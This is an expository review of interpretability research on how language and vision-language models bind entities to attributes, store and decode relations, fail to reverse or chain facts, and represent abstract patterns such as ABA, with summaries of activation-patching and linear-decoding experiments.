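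Prakash and colleagues studied stories in which two characters fill containers with drinks, for example "Ann fills the jar with beer. Bob fills the cup with coffee. What does Bob believe the cup contains?" They propose that the model answers in two lookbacks:

1. While reading, the model marks the order of the characters, containers and drinks.
2. The token "coffee" stores the address "second character, second container" with the payload "second drink".
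3. At the end of the question, a pointer to the second character and second container retrieves "second drink".
4. "Second drink" becomes a new pointer, which retrieves the word "coffee".

To test the last step, they reversed the order of the story and changed the drinks, as in "Bob fills the cup with tea. Ann fills the jar with water", but kept the question. They then copied the final token's vector from this story into the model's run on the original story. In Llama 3 70B, copying it after layer 56 changed the answer to "tea", so by then the vector held the answer. Copying it between layers 34 and 52 changed the answer to "beer", which is wrong for both stories. A pointer to the first drink should produce this result, because beer comes first in the original story.

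If Ann can't see what Bob does, the correct answer to "What does Ann believe the cup contains?" is "unknown". Adding the sentence "Ann can observe Bob's actions" changes the answer to "coffee". Prakash and colleagues found that this sentence creates another address and pointer. Copying only the sentence's vectors into a story where one character can't see the other changed the model's answer at layers 10 to 23, and copying only the vectors from the question onwards changed it after layer 31. Between these layers, neither set of vectors was enough alone, but copying both changed the answer, as expected if a new pointer needs a matching new address. The payload seems to identify the character being watched, although two characters are too few to establish this.

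The experiments used 80 stories for which the model had answered correctly, so they explain only its successes. Prakash and colleagues report similar results for Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen2.5 14B.

### Three ways to find the answer in a long list

Two pairs are easy to tell apart by order, but longer lists are harder. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) used lists of up to 20 groups and found that models combine three ways of retrieving an answer. The positional mechanism selects the group at a particular place in the list. The lexical mechanism selects the group that contains the word in the question. The reflexive mechanism uses a pointer to the answer itself.

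Models need a reflexive mechanism because a token can't draw on later tokens. If "key" comes after "Bob" in a passage, the model can answer "What does Bob have?" by searching for a token marked "Bob" and finding "key". It can't answer "Who has the key?" the same way, because the vector at "Bob" can't contain information about the key. It first has to use "key" to retrieve a pointer to Bob, and then follow the pointer.

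All three mechanisms normally lead to the same answer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues separated them by copying the final token's vector between two carefully designed passages, just before the model retrieves the answer. A version with our example would be:

- **Original:** Ann has the cup, Bob has the key, Cara has the map, Dan has the pen. Who has the pen?
- **Source of the copied vector:** Cara has the cup, Bob has the map, Ann has the key, Dan has the pen. Who has the key?

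| Mechanism | What the copied vector holds | Answer in the original passage |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | Third group | Cara |
| Lexical | "Key" | Bob |
| Reflexive | Pointer to Ann | Ann |
| No effect | – | Dan |

"Ann" is also the correct answer to the second passage, so the copied vector might hold the answer instead of a pointer. To rule this out, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used second passages whose answer didn't appear in the original, such as one where Eve had the key. When they copied the vector at the layer they were testing, the model did not answer "Eve", which suggests that the vector held a pointer with nothing to point to in the original passage. When they copied it one layer later, the model did answer "Eve", so it could name someone absent from the passage once it had retrieved the name.

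In Gemma 2 2B, with 20 groups, the positional mechanism almost completely determined the answer at the start and end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of answers. Many of the others came from groups close to the indicated position, so the model seems to retain approximate information about position. The lexical mechanism was more important when the answer came last in its group, and the reflexive mechanism was more important when it came first.

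Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the three in a formula that gives each group i a score:

score(i) = w_pos · N(i; p, σₚ²) + w_lex(l) · [i = l] + w_ref(r) · [i = r]

Here p, l and r are the groups indicated by the positional, lexical and reflexive signals. N is a bell curve centred on p, whose width σₚ is greatest in the middle of the list. Each square bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The weights w come from fitting the formula to the model's behaviour. A final step turns the scores into probabilities.

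They fitted the formula to 70% of the 8,000 possible combinations of p, l and r and tested it on combinations left out of the fitting. The table shows how closely its predictions matched Gemma 2 2B's probabilities for answers at each of three places within a group. A score of 1 means the two were identical.

| Predictor | Answer first | Answer second | Answer third |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
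| No positional term | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| No lexical term | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| No reflexive term | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Exact position only | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

Using only the exact position does worse than treating all groups equally, because it puts all the probability on one group and gets no credit for near misses. The formula is still a simplification because it adds the three signals independently, while Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that nearby signals can strengthen or suppress each other.

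The formula also implies which mistakes a model should make. In ordinary use, all three signals point to the same group, and the lexical and reflexive signals sharpen the vague positional one. If those two weaken, wrong answers should come mostly from neighbouring groups in the middle of the list. This is an extrapolation, since the scores in the table come from runs with copied vectors, but results from longer texts give it some support. With 500 tokens of filler between groups, the lexical signal weakened and the positional signal almost disappeared for most of the first half of the list. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that this could explain why language models often miss information in the middle of long inputs.

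The pattern appeared in nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Two of the models were tested on all ten tasks and the other seven on two. Fits of the formula are reported only for Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B.

### Several entities at one token, and facts that change

A token can also hold information about an entity mentioned earlier. *Slot Machines* (2026) finds separate "slots" for the current and previous entities. The same trait has nearly perpendicular directions in the two slots, which resembles the echo features that Wattenberg and Viégas predicted for matrix binding. The previous-entity slot has limited uses, and the non-frontier models the paper examines struggle with a task that seems to require several bindings at one token. Newer frontier models can do the task, so they may have better mechanisms, but the paper doesn't establish which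 mechanisms they use.

Bindings can also change, as when Ann gives the cup to Bob. A model could keep an updated record of who has what, or it could store the events and work out the answer when asked. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) looked for such a record using passages in which the contents of several boxes change. In Llama 3.1 70B, probes found no consistent representation of all the boxes at the final token. This suggests that the model works out the answer when asked, though it may hold the record in a form that the probes can't detect.

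### Learning to follow a chain of assignments

The studies discussed so far examined models after training. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, followed a transformer with 37.8 million parameters as it learned to bind variables to values. Each input was a 17-line program with lines such as k = 2, b = k and a = b, followed by a question about one variable. To find the value of a, the model has to trace it to b, then to k and then to 2. The programs required up to four such steps and contained other chains that were irrelevant or branched off from the correct one.

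Training had three phases. For the first 800 steps, the model learned only that the answer should be a number, and it was right about 12% of the time. Accuracy then jumped to 56% as the model learned to answer with a number from the first or second line. This shortcut often works because Wu and colleagues generated the programs in a way that tends to put the start of a long chain near the top. In the last phase, from about step 34,000, the model learned to follow chains in general, and its accuracy eventually passed 99.9% on new programs.

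To see how the trained model does this, Wu and colleagues changed the number at the start of the chain and copied the resulting vectors into the original run, one token and layer at a time. In most programs, the number moved along the chain from one assignment to the next in successive layers. One attention head took part in two steps, which suggests that the model uses similar representations for both. In four-step programs, however, the researchers could not trace the number past the second assignment.

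The vectors also encoded variable names and numbers in separate subspaces. Swapping only the number part produced the predicted answer 92% of the time, and swapping only the name part did so 87% of the time. This separation lets the network use the residual stream as addressable memory, with the variable name as the address and the number as the content.

The model kept using its first-line shortcut. When the answer was on line 1, copying the final token's vector at layer 2, well before the chain-following layers, still changed the answer in over 80% of cases. A model can therefore perform well by using both a general method and a shortcut. The study covers one small model trained on a single task, so large language models may learn binding differently.

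### Binding errors in images

Vision-language models, which take images and text as input, face the same problem with objects. They divide an image into patches and compute a vector for each one. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) found in *Visual symbolic mechanisms* that Qwen2-VL 7B uses locations in the image as tags. Suppose an image shows a red cup on the left and a blue key on the right, and the model has to complete the caption "This is an image with a red cup and a". Some attention heads compute the location of the missing object. Heads in later layers then use that location to retrieve "blue" and "key".

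To test this, Assouel and colleagues swapped the location tags of two objects in the vectors that attention heads use to find them. In images with four objects, the model then output the other object's colour in 93–99% of cases, depending on the locations.

These models still make many binding errors. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) notes that their accuracy drops noticeably when a scene is cluttered or its objects share features. It defines binding as the information a representation contains about which of all possible objects are present. For the image above, the representation would have to rule out a blue cup and a red key.

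*Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) traced the errors to the reuse of features. In Qwen2.5-VL 7B, objects that shared a colour or shape had partly similar vectors. The pattern of similarities correlated at 0.93 with the pattern expected if features are reused, and at 0.63 with the pattern expected if every combination has a separate code. When the model searched for a green T, it attended mainly to distractors that shared one feature with the target, such as a green L or a red T. Reusing features helps a network represent new combinations, but it also makes similar objects easier to confuse.

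One remedy is to process objects one at a time. Molmo 7B can do this by writing each object's coordinates before it answers. Its attention moves from object to object as it writes, although its training never specified where attention should go. Replacing the attention pattern for one object with the pattern for another made the model more likely to write the other object's coordinates, so attention influences where the model points. Haputhanthri and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-VL 7B, Gemma 3 12B and LLaVA 1.5 7B to point. They report that this eliminated binding errors in their tasks and helped the models generalise beyond the training examples. However, a model has to write more text for each additional object.

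## How do networks store relations between things they learned in training?

Training must store a relation such as "Rome is the capital of Italy" in the network's weights, because the network has to produce "Rome" whenever it is asked for Italy's capital. If a prompt includes "Bob has the key", the network only has to keep that pairing in its vectors until the end of the prompt.

### Hinton's family trees

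Geoffrey Hinton published the classic experiment on stored relations in 1986. He trained a network on facts about two invented families, one English and one Italian, with 12 people each and family trees of the same shape. Each fact, such as "Colin has father James", linked two people by one of 12 relations. The network had to produce the second person when given the first person and the relation.

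The input had one unit for each person and one for each relation, so nothing in it marked Colin as similar to his sister Charlotte. The 24 person units fed into a layer of only six units, and the relation units fed into another six. A central layer of 12 units combined the outputs of these two groups, and two further layers turned the result into an answer.

The network had only six numbers to represent each person, so it had to find properties that many facts shared. One unit separated the English family from the Italian one, another encoded a person's generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family. Hinton hadn't supplied any of these features. They are useful because they turn part of a relation into a general rule. For example, a father is one generation above his child and belongs to the same family.

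Hinton trained the network on 100 of the 104 facts. It got the other four right in one training run and three of them right in another. Four facts make a very small test, but a network that had only memorised the 100 facts would have had no basis for getting the others right.

### Relations as arrows and matrices

In 2013, Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that vectors trained only to predict nearby words also capture some relations between words. Subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector close to "queen", and Paris − France + Spain is close to Madrid. Each relation corresponds to a difference between vectors that is roughly the same for every pair of words with that relation. Zhang and McCoy showed that tensor products imply a similar regularity for whole sentences.

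*Relational Word Embeddings* (Camacho-Collados, Espinosa-Anke and Schockaert, 2019) reports that these analogies work for fewer relations than researchers first expected. The usual test also overstates how well they work, because it excludes the three input words from the possible answers. Tal Linzen showed in 2016 that without this exclusion the nearest word is often one of the inputs. Another problem is that word vectors mainly record similarity. Berlin and Moscow have similar vectors, so the vector from Moscow to Germany resembles the one from Berlin to Germany. *Relational Word Embeddings* cites a method that accepted both cities as the capital of Germany for this reason.

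Knowledge-graph embeddings are designed to have such regularities. A knowledge graph is a list of facts of the form (subject, relation, object), and an embedding gives each subject a vector s and each object a vector o. In the translation model that Antoine Bordes and colleagues introduced in 2013, each relation is also a vector, r, and training adjusts the vectors to bring s + r close to o for every fact.

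Adding a vector r can't represent some relations. If Ann and Bob are siblings, then a + r = b and b + r = a, so r must be zero and Ann and Bob must have the same vector. A matrix can represent this relation without making them identical. If a is (1, 2) and b is (2, 1), a matrix that swaps the two numbers turns each sibling into the other. Alberto Paccanaro and Hinton had used matrices for relations since 2000. But a matrix gives only one output for each input, so it can't return two children for the same parent.

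### Reading facts from a language model

Nobody builds arrows or matrices for relations into a language model. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested whether it nevertheless behaves as though it had a matrix for each relation. When GPT-J, an open model from 2021, continues "Miles Davis plays the" with "trumpet", many non-linear layers lie between the middle-layer vector for "Miles Davis" and the final vector that determines the next word. For a fixed relation, the question is whether a single formula can replace all of these layers:

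o ≈ W s + b

In the approximation o ≈ Ws + b, s is the subject's vector and o is the final vector. Hernandez and colleagues calculated W, without training it, from the model's derivatives, which measure how much each number in o changes when each number in s changes slightly. If the model had one input and one output, with a value of 5 and a slope of 3 at s = 2, the straight-line approximation would be 5 + 3(s − 2) = 3s − 1, so W would be 3 and b would be −1. For a real relation, they averaged W and b over eight subjects and tested the result on other subjects. They also had to multiply W by a constant (2.25 for GPT-J) because the derivatives underestimated how much o changes.

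They tested the formula on 47 relations, using only facts that GPT-J got right. In 48% of the relations, it gave the same answer as GPT-J for most subjects. Using b alone, as in word analogies, worked less well, and so did applying W to the subject's initial vector. The second result suggests that the earlier layers first have to add facts about Miles Davis to the vector for his name.

The formula can also be inverted to change the model's answer. To make the model answer "guitar" instead of "trumpet", one adds W⁻¹(o_guitar − o_trumpet) to the vector for Miles Davis, where W⁻¹ is an approximate inverse of W. For almost all relations, these edits succeeded more often than the formula correctly predicted the model's answers. So an approximation can be good enough to steer the model without fully reproducing its computation.

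Hernandez and colleagues also used the formula to find knowledge that a model has but doesn't express. They repeated a false statement in the prompt, such as "The capital city of England is Oslo", to get GPT-J to repeat it. GPT-J's top answer was correct in only 2% of cases, while the formula's was correct in 54%.

Linear methods failed on some relations. GPT-J could name the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear method reproduced more than 6% of its answers. The methods did worst on relations whose answers are names of people or companies. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that there may be too many possible names for a single layer to encode linearly.

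### Which relations become linear

The training data explains part of the difference. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, counted how often the subjects and objects of 24 relations occur together in the training text. The success rate of edits correlated more strongly with this count (0.82) than with the frequency of the subjects (0.66) or objects (0.59) alone. Edits succeeded more than 90% of the time on average once pairs had appeared together in the training data about 1,000 times for OLMo 7B, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for OLMo 1B. In the OLMo models, whether pairs reached this number early or late in training made little difference.

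OLMo 7B can recall facts accurately even when it doesn't represent the relation involved linearly. It named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time, but edits worked in only 44% of cases, and the average star appeared with its constellation about 21 times in the training data. It isn't known how the model retrieves such facts.

Even a good linear map may not represent the relation it was fitted to. In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) trained a map for each relation and tried it on the subjects of every other relation. Three of the maps gave the gender that GPT-J associates with an occupation, a university degree or a personal characteristic, and these were almost interchangeable. Maps for different relations whose answers are countries also worked on each other's subjects. Christ and colleagues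 conclude that the maps mostly extract broad properties such as "country" or "gender".

This sharing may help explain why the maps compress so well. Storing 47 of them separately takes about 788 million numbers, but a shared structure with fewer than one million did better than maps compressed one at a time. But on a larger set of 79 relations, the compressed maps got only 42% of new subjects right, compared with 30% for always guessing the most common answer. The shared structure also produced good maps for new relations only when they closely resembled ones it was trained on. Arithmetic was an exception, since after training on relations such as "plus 6", the structure averaged 96% on operations left out of training.

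If W extracts only a broad property, something else has to distinguish a country's capital from its largest city. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, found that the constant b largely does this. They took the subject part of the formula, W s, from one relation and combined it with the constant from another. The table shows how many answers were correct:

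| Relation given by the constant | Subjects | Its own subject part | The other relation's subject part | Constant alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital city | 22 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Largest city | 22 | 12 | 8 | 0 |
| Playing position | 24 | 19 | 21 | 7 |
| Sport | 24 | 22 | 21 | 6 |

All 22 countries have a capital that isn't their largest city. Suppose, for illustration, that the subject part for Turkey gives Istanbul 5 points, Ankara 4 and Paris 0. If the constant for "capital" adds 3 points to every capital, Ankara scores highest with 7, followed by Istanbul with 5 and Paris with 3. Both parts are needed to get Ankara, because the constant raises every capital equally and the subject part doesn't depend on which city the question asks for.

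This suggests that a relation is easy to decode linearly if the subject's vector already makes the answer prominent. To test this, Rohweder and colleagues measured how strongly a model associates each subject with the answer under the neutral prompt "… is known for", which doesn't mention the relation. Across 28 relations in OLMo 3 7B, this measure had a correlation of 0.74 with how well the linear formula worked. The correlation was only 0.46 for how often the subject and object appeared together in the training text. The 0.46 isn't directly comparable with the figure from Merullo and colleagues, who used a different score and set of relations.

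The correlation was lower in the six other models, between 0.43 and 0.69, and it doesn't prove that the formula uses the same information. The dataset also has problems that affect much of this research. An answer counts as correct if its first token is right, and when the model was asked which university each of 91 people attended, its answer began with "University" for 54 of them. Some names lead the model to the wrong entity. For the actor Rolf Thommessen, the first association was with whistleblowing, apparently because a law firm called Thommessen is known for it.

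### Learning "A is B" without "B is A"

A symbolic database that contains "Tom Smith's wife is Mary Stone" can be searched from either name, but what a language model can retrieve depends on which part of the fact came first in its training text. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne". The model gave the right name 96.7% of the time when asked for the composer, but the right description only 0.1% of the time when given the name. For facts learned with the name first, accuracy was 50.0% in the original direction and zero in reverse, where the model assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random one.

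Rephrasing the facts, using larger models and including other facts in both orders didn't help the models reverse facts they had learned in training. They can reverse a fact that appears in the prompt, so they don't lack the logic. GPT-4 showed a similar gap on facts about real people. It named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. This is weaker evidence because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in GPT-4's training data.

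The linear formula suggests why direction matters. Learning "A is B" requires the vector for A to lead to B, but doesn't require the vector for B to lead to A. W has an approximate inverse, but the model doesn't compute it when a question starts from B.

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, trace the failure to how a network represents the same person in two positions. When the network reads "Mary Stone", its lower layers build a representation of her from the tokens of her name. When it predicts "Mary Stone" as an answer, its upper layers represent her, possibly in a different form. If training never connects the two forms, a fact learned with her as the answer won't be available when she is the subject.

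To test this, Wang and Sun first removed names and gave each entity its own learnable vector. They trained ordinary transformers on one group of entities with every fact in both directions, and on a second group with each fact in only one direction. The models reversed facts about the second group well, with an average score between 0.81 and 0.98 on a scale where ranking the right answer first scores 1 and ranking it second scores 1/2. When the entities had two-token names that overlapped, like first names and surnames, accuracy dropped to zero.

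They blame part of this on interference during learning. Suppose two people have similar names, so that reading them activates some of the same units. Let α and β be the activations for persons a and b. If L is the error that training reduces and η is the step size, one training step changes the representation of b by

Δb = −η‖β‖² ∂L/∂b − η(α · β) ∂L/∂a

The first term is the intended change. The second is a change meant for *a*, and it is zero only if the two names activate completely different units.

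Wang and Sun then changed the design so that the network predicts the representation of the next entity instead of the tokens of its name. The network could then reverse many facts, but it did worse as more names overlapped. Adding a memory layer that keeps different names apart improved its performance considerably, but the same layer didn't help an ordinary transformer. These results support both parts of the explanation. However, the researchers had to tell the network where each entity began and ended, and every name referred to exactly one entity. Ordinary text doesn't meet either condition.

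Changing the training can also help. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on both ordinary text and text with the word order reversed but names left intact, which greatly improved their performance on reversal tasks. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy on one reversal task for GLM, a model trained with a different objective, compared with zero for Llama. Wang and Sun object that such methods work around the problem, because the network still doesn't store the two directions as a single fact.

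### Chaining two stored facts

Suppose a model has learned that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies* and, separately, that he was born in Norway. To answer which country the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* was born in, it has to retrieve Hawthorne, then use that result to retrieve Norway. If it writes out its reasoning, Hawthorne's name becomes part of the text and the second step is an ordinary lookup. If it answers immediately, both lookups have to happen in a single pass through its layers.

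A model can fail to combine two facts because it finishes looking up the first after the layers that could look up the second have already run. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran et al., 2024) found that models often identify the intermediate entity in their early layers and look up the second fact in later ones. The researchers copied vectors from later layers back into earlier ones so that the model could process them again. For up to 66% of the questions that models had got wrong, at least one such transfer produced the right answer. This measure is generous because it counts the best of many attempts, but it shows that the model often had the information it needed.

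In 2024, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Owain Evans trained language models on pairs of invented facts. When the two facts appeared in separate documents, the models could combine them by writing out the steps, but did no better than chance otherwise. They did better when both facts appeared in the same document, and a 2025 version of the work found that they could also combine an invented fact with one they knew from their original training. The failure therefore doesn't extend to all two-step questions, and success on familiar facts may overstate how well a model can combine new ones.

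Much longer training helps networks combine facts in some cases. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024), Boshi Wang and colleagues trained small transformers on invented facts and many two-step conclusions drawn from them. The models memorised the training data first and learned to draw new conclusions only much later, a delay known as grokking. Even then, they could combine only facts that had appeared in other two-step conclusions during training.

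Where the trained network stored facts explains this limit. The lower layers performed the first lookup and the upper layers performed the second, so a fact had to be stored in the upper layers to be used in the second step. Nothing in training led the network to store a fact there if it had seen that fact only on its own. Sharing weights between the lower and upper layers helped because it made the same stored fact available for both steps.

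Some chains also require reversal. Wang and Sun give the example of a network that has stored "X equals 5", "Y equals 3" and "X plus Y equals Z". After adding 5 and 3, it has to go from the number 8 back to the variable Z before it can use Z in another sum. Their modified network solved problems whose answer was three such steps from the known values, while standard transformers failed. The largest set of problems averaged 6,500 stored facts.

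### Memory as a map

A lookup table stores each fact separately, so finding a distant connection requires following one fact after another. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025), Shahriar Noroozizadeh, Vaishnavh Nagarajan and colleagues found that networks often store facts in a way that avoids this step-by-step search.

In one experiment, networks memorised the individual links of graphs in which many long arms extend from one central node. They then had to find the path from the centre to the end of a given arm. The first node after the centre is the hardest to predict, because a network that stored the links as a lookup table could identify the right arm only by tracing it back from the end, one link at a time. Transformers learned to find the path even for arms whose full path they hadn't seen in training.

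They could do so because nodes on the same arm had similar vectors, even if those nodes never appeared together in the training data. If the vectors for arm A all point roughly along (1, 0) and those for arm B along (0, 1), one inner product is enough to match the end of an arm with its first node, which would otherwise take many lookups.

It is less obvious why training on individual links should produce such a map. Noroozizadeh and colleagues looked for an answer in Node2Vec, a simpler method for turning the nodes of a graph into vectors. There, training favours patterns that change as little as possible from one node to the next. For a chain of four nodes, the slowest-changing pattern, apart from giving all nodes the same value, is roughly 0.92, 0.38, −0.38, −0.92. These numbers put the nodes in order and place the two ends furthest apart, although no link joins them. The researchers found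 that the map appeared even when a lookup table would have needed no more space, so a need to save space doesn't explain it. (Networks can also form maps of graphs that appear only in the prompt.)

This result and the failures on two-step questions may be compatible, because the tasks differ. In the star-shaped graph, every link is of the same kind, and nearby nodes mostly belong to the same arm. Random facts about composers and their countries of birth have no such pattern, so placing related items close together would help much less.

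### How one fact can unlock many

Once a network has a map of entities, a single new fact can change its answers to many questions. In *A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning*, Rydel (2026) works out when this happens in simple linear networks that represent relations as arrows. Each fact requires x_a + r ≈ x_b, where x_a and x_b are the positions of two entities and r is the arrow for the relation.

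Suppose Ann, Bob and Cara live one house apart on a street, at positions 0, 1 and 2. Dan, Eve and Finn also live one house apart, but the network hasn't learned where their group is, so their positions are t, t + 1 and t + 2. It can't compare anyone in the first group with anyone in the second. If it then learns that Dan lives one house past Cara, t must be 3, which settles all nine comparisons between the groups.

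Rydel tested this with two larger groups and 80 comparisons between them. Before training on the linking fact, networks with one, two or three layers of weights got at most one comparison right on average. Afterwards, they averaged 77.8, 79.9 and 80.0 right, while identical networks not trained on that fact stayed below one. In 468 of 600 cases, learning the new fact also made the network lose at least one fact it had already learned, but it recovered in all but one of those cases.

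The same reasoning applies to rules that combine relations. If the network learns that x leads from a to b, y leads from b to c, and z leads from a to c, then r_z must equal r_x + r_y. If z appears in training only between unrelated entities, r_z need not equal that sum, and more training on the same facts can't determine whether it does. Adding one z fact that links the two ends of a known x-then-y path raised accuracy on other unseen combinations from at most 11% in networks without such a link to 77% with one layer and 100% with two or three.

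A rule can also be fully determined and still take a long time to learn. For a one-layer network, the theory gives its error after time t as

error(t) = Σₖ cₖ e^(−λₖt/τ)

Each term k is one combination of the positions and arrows, cₖ is its initial contribution to the error, and τ sets the overall speed of learning. λₖ measures how strongly the training facts constrain that combination. The larger λₖ is, the faster the term disappears, and a term with λₖ = 0 never disappears. The set of these values is the "spectrum" in the title. In an experiment with 16 rules, the typical learning time in one-layer networks ranged from 4,000 to about 21,400 passes through the data. The theory predicted almost all of these times to within 25 passes.

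In Rydel's theory, a network might fail to combine facts either because the training data don't determine the answer or because the network needs more training. Language models can also fail for a reason that the theory excludes. Rydel's networks have only one position for each entity and one arrow for each relation, so a change to either affects every fact that uses it. A language model may store the same fact differently in its lower and upper layers, or represent a person differently as subject and as answer, so learning a new fact may not change everything that depends on it. Rydel cites two studies of fact editing in which language models repeated an edited fact correctly but didn't update the answers that followed from it.

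## How do networks represent a pattern that applies to any item?

"Ga ti ga" and "li na li" share no syllables, but in both the third syllable repeats the first. This pattern is usually written ABA, and the pattern of "ga ti ti" is written ABB. Someone who has learned ABA can complete "wo fe …" without ever having heard "wo" or "fe". Stored facts such as "Rome is the capital of Italy" can't provide this ability, because they concern particular items and ABA applies to any item.

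### Infants and the argument for variables

In 1999, Gary Marcus and colleagues tested whether seven-month-old infants can learn such patterns. Sixteen infants listened to two or three minutes of synthetic speech made up of three-syllable sentences, which all followed the pattern ABA for some infants and ABB for the others. They then heard sentences made of new syllables, such as "wo fe wo" and "wo fe fe", from a speaker behind a flashing light. On average, the infants looked at the light for 9.0 seconds when the pattern was unfamiliar and 6.3 seconds when it was familiar. Fifteen of the 16 infants looked longer when the pattern was unfamiliar.

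Two more experiments, each with a new group of 16 infants, ruled out simpler explanations. The first used syllables chosen so that the infants couldn't rely on the order of sound features, such as voiced and unvoiced consonants. The second compared AAB with ABB, which both contain a doubled syllable, so noticing the doubling wasn't enough to tell them apart. Fifteen infants in the first of these experiments and all 16 in the second again looked longer when they heard the unfamiliar pattern.

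Marcus and colleagues concluded that infants learn rules with variables, such as "the first item is the same as the third". A learner that only records how often one syllable follows another has no data on "wo" or "fe", so the two test sentences are equally new to it. The simple recurrent network, a popular model of language learning at the time, also failed in their simulations. This network learns separate weights for each word, and training changes a weight in proportion to the activity of the unit it comes from. If "wo" never occurs in training, the weights from its unit never change to reflect the pattern.

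Others replied that a suitable network could learn the patterns without such rules. *Artificial grammar learning by infants* argues that a perceptual explanation is simpler and fits a wider range of experiments on how infants lose interest in familiar things. It supports this with an auto-associator, a network that learns to reproduce its own input.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. If a learner records whether the third item matches the first, instead of which items it heard, the record is "yes" for every ABA sentence and "no" for every ABB sentence, so simple counting is enough to learn the pattern. But the learner still needs a way to compare any two items, and a network with an unrelated unit for each word doesn't have one. Attention heads in transformers can compare tokens by taking inner products of their vectors.

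It is also unclear how general the infants' rules are. Saffran, Pollak and colleagues (2006) found in *Dog is a dog is a dog* that seven-month-olds can learn ABA and ABB patterns from pictures of dogs and cats. But in a 2007 experiment by Marcus and colleagues, infants of the same age failed to learn similar patterns from musical tones.

### Three kinds of attention head

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for the mechanism that lets language models continue such patterns. Their prompts contained two complete examples and an incomplete third, all made of random tokens:

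- iac, ilege, iac
- ptest, yi, ptest
- ks, ixe, …

The correct continuation is "ks". Llama 3.1 70B answered 95% of such prompts correctly, although nothing it had learned about these particular tokens could help. Yang and colleagues propose that it works in three stages:

1. In early layers, *symbol abstraction heads* compare the tokens within each example and mark the third one with its role. Here, "iac" and "ptest" both get role A.
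2. In middle layers, *symbolic induction heads* at the end of the prompt collect the roles of these third items and predict that the next item will also have role A.
3. In late layers, *retrieval heads* find the token with role A in the incomplete example, which is "ks", and copy it to the output.

The first stage depends on a separation between what a head compares and what it passes on. For each token, a head computes a query, a key and a value. The match between one token's query and another's key determines how much of the second token's value the head passes on. If the values identified the tokens, the head would copy "iac". Yang and colleagues propose that they identify only a token's place within its example. The output at the third item is then roughly

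a₁p₁ + a₂p₂

where p₁ and p₂ are vectors for first and second place, and a₁ and a₂ are the attention weights. In an ABA example, the third item matches the first, so a₁ is large and the output is close to p₁, whichever tokens the example contains. In an ABB example, the output is close to p₂.

The second stage resembles a known mechanism, the ordinary induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies whatever followed it. A symbolic induction head could do the same with roles, by looking up which role followed B last time. It could instead look up which role the item in the same position had last time. Both methods give the same answer for ABA and ABB, so Yang and colleagues used four-item patterns such as AABA and ABCB to tell them apart. The heads' queries and keys fitted the second method better.

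The third stage uses the role as a pointer, much as in the lookbacks Prakash and colleagues described. For this to work, the model must already have bound each role to its token. Yang and colleagues assume it does this by adding something like a binding tag.

### Testing the three stages

To find the heads, Yang and colleagues copied activations from one prompt into another. They needed to distinguish a head that carries the role A from one that carries the token "ks", so they used two kinds of source prompt:

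| Test | Original prompt | Source of the copied activations |
|---|---|---|
| Role | iac ilege iac, ptest yi ptest, ks ixe | ilege iac iac, yi ptest ptest, ixe ks |
| Token | iac ilege iac, ptest yi ptest, ks ixe | iac ilege iac, ptest yi ptest, ixe ks |

In the role test, both prompts have the answer "ks", but the first follows ABA and the second ABB. Copying an activation that holds only the token "ks" therefore changes nothing, while copying one that holds role B should push the model towards "ixe". In the token test, both prompts follow ABA and only the answer differs, so only activations that hold the token should have an effect.

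The score for each head is how far the copy shifts the model's output towards "ixe" and away from "ks":

score = (logit of ixe − logit of ks, after copying) − (the same difference before copying)

A logit is the number a model assigns to a possible next token before converting these numbers into probabilities. If the logit for "ks" is 4 higher than the logit for "ixe" before the copy and 1 higher afterwards, the score is 3, although the model still answers "ks". A shift of 1 multiplies the odds in favour of "ixe" by 2.7. In Llama 3.1 70B, the strongest single heads scored only about 0.5 in the first stage and about 1 in the other two.

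As the hypothesis predicted, copying changed the role at the third item of each example in early layers, the role at the end of the prompt in middle layers, and the token at the end of the prompt in late layers. When Yang and colleagues removed the highest-scoring heads of any of the three types, the probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. Removing heads at random had the same effect only after nearly all of the model's 5,120 heads were gone.

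They also checked what the heads' outputs represent by comparing them across prompts. If an output holds only the role, two prompts with the same role should give similar outputs even when their tokens differ. The table shows how well the observed similarities correlated with those expected for pure roles and for pure tokens:

| Heads | Expected for roles | Expected for tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction | 0.56 | 0.24 |
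| Symbolic induction | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| Retrieval | 0.11 | 0.35 |

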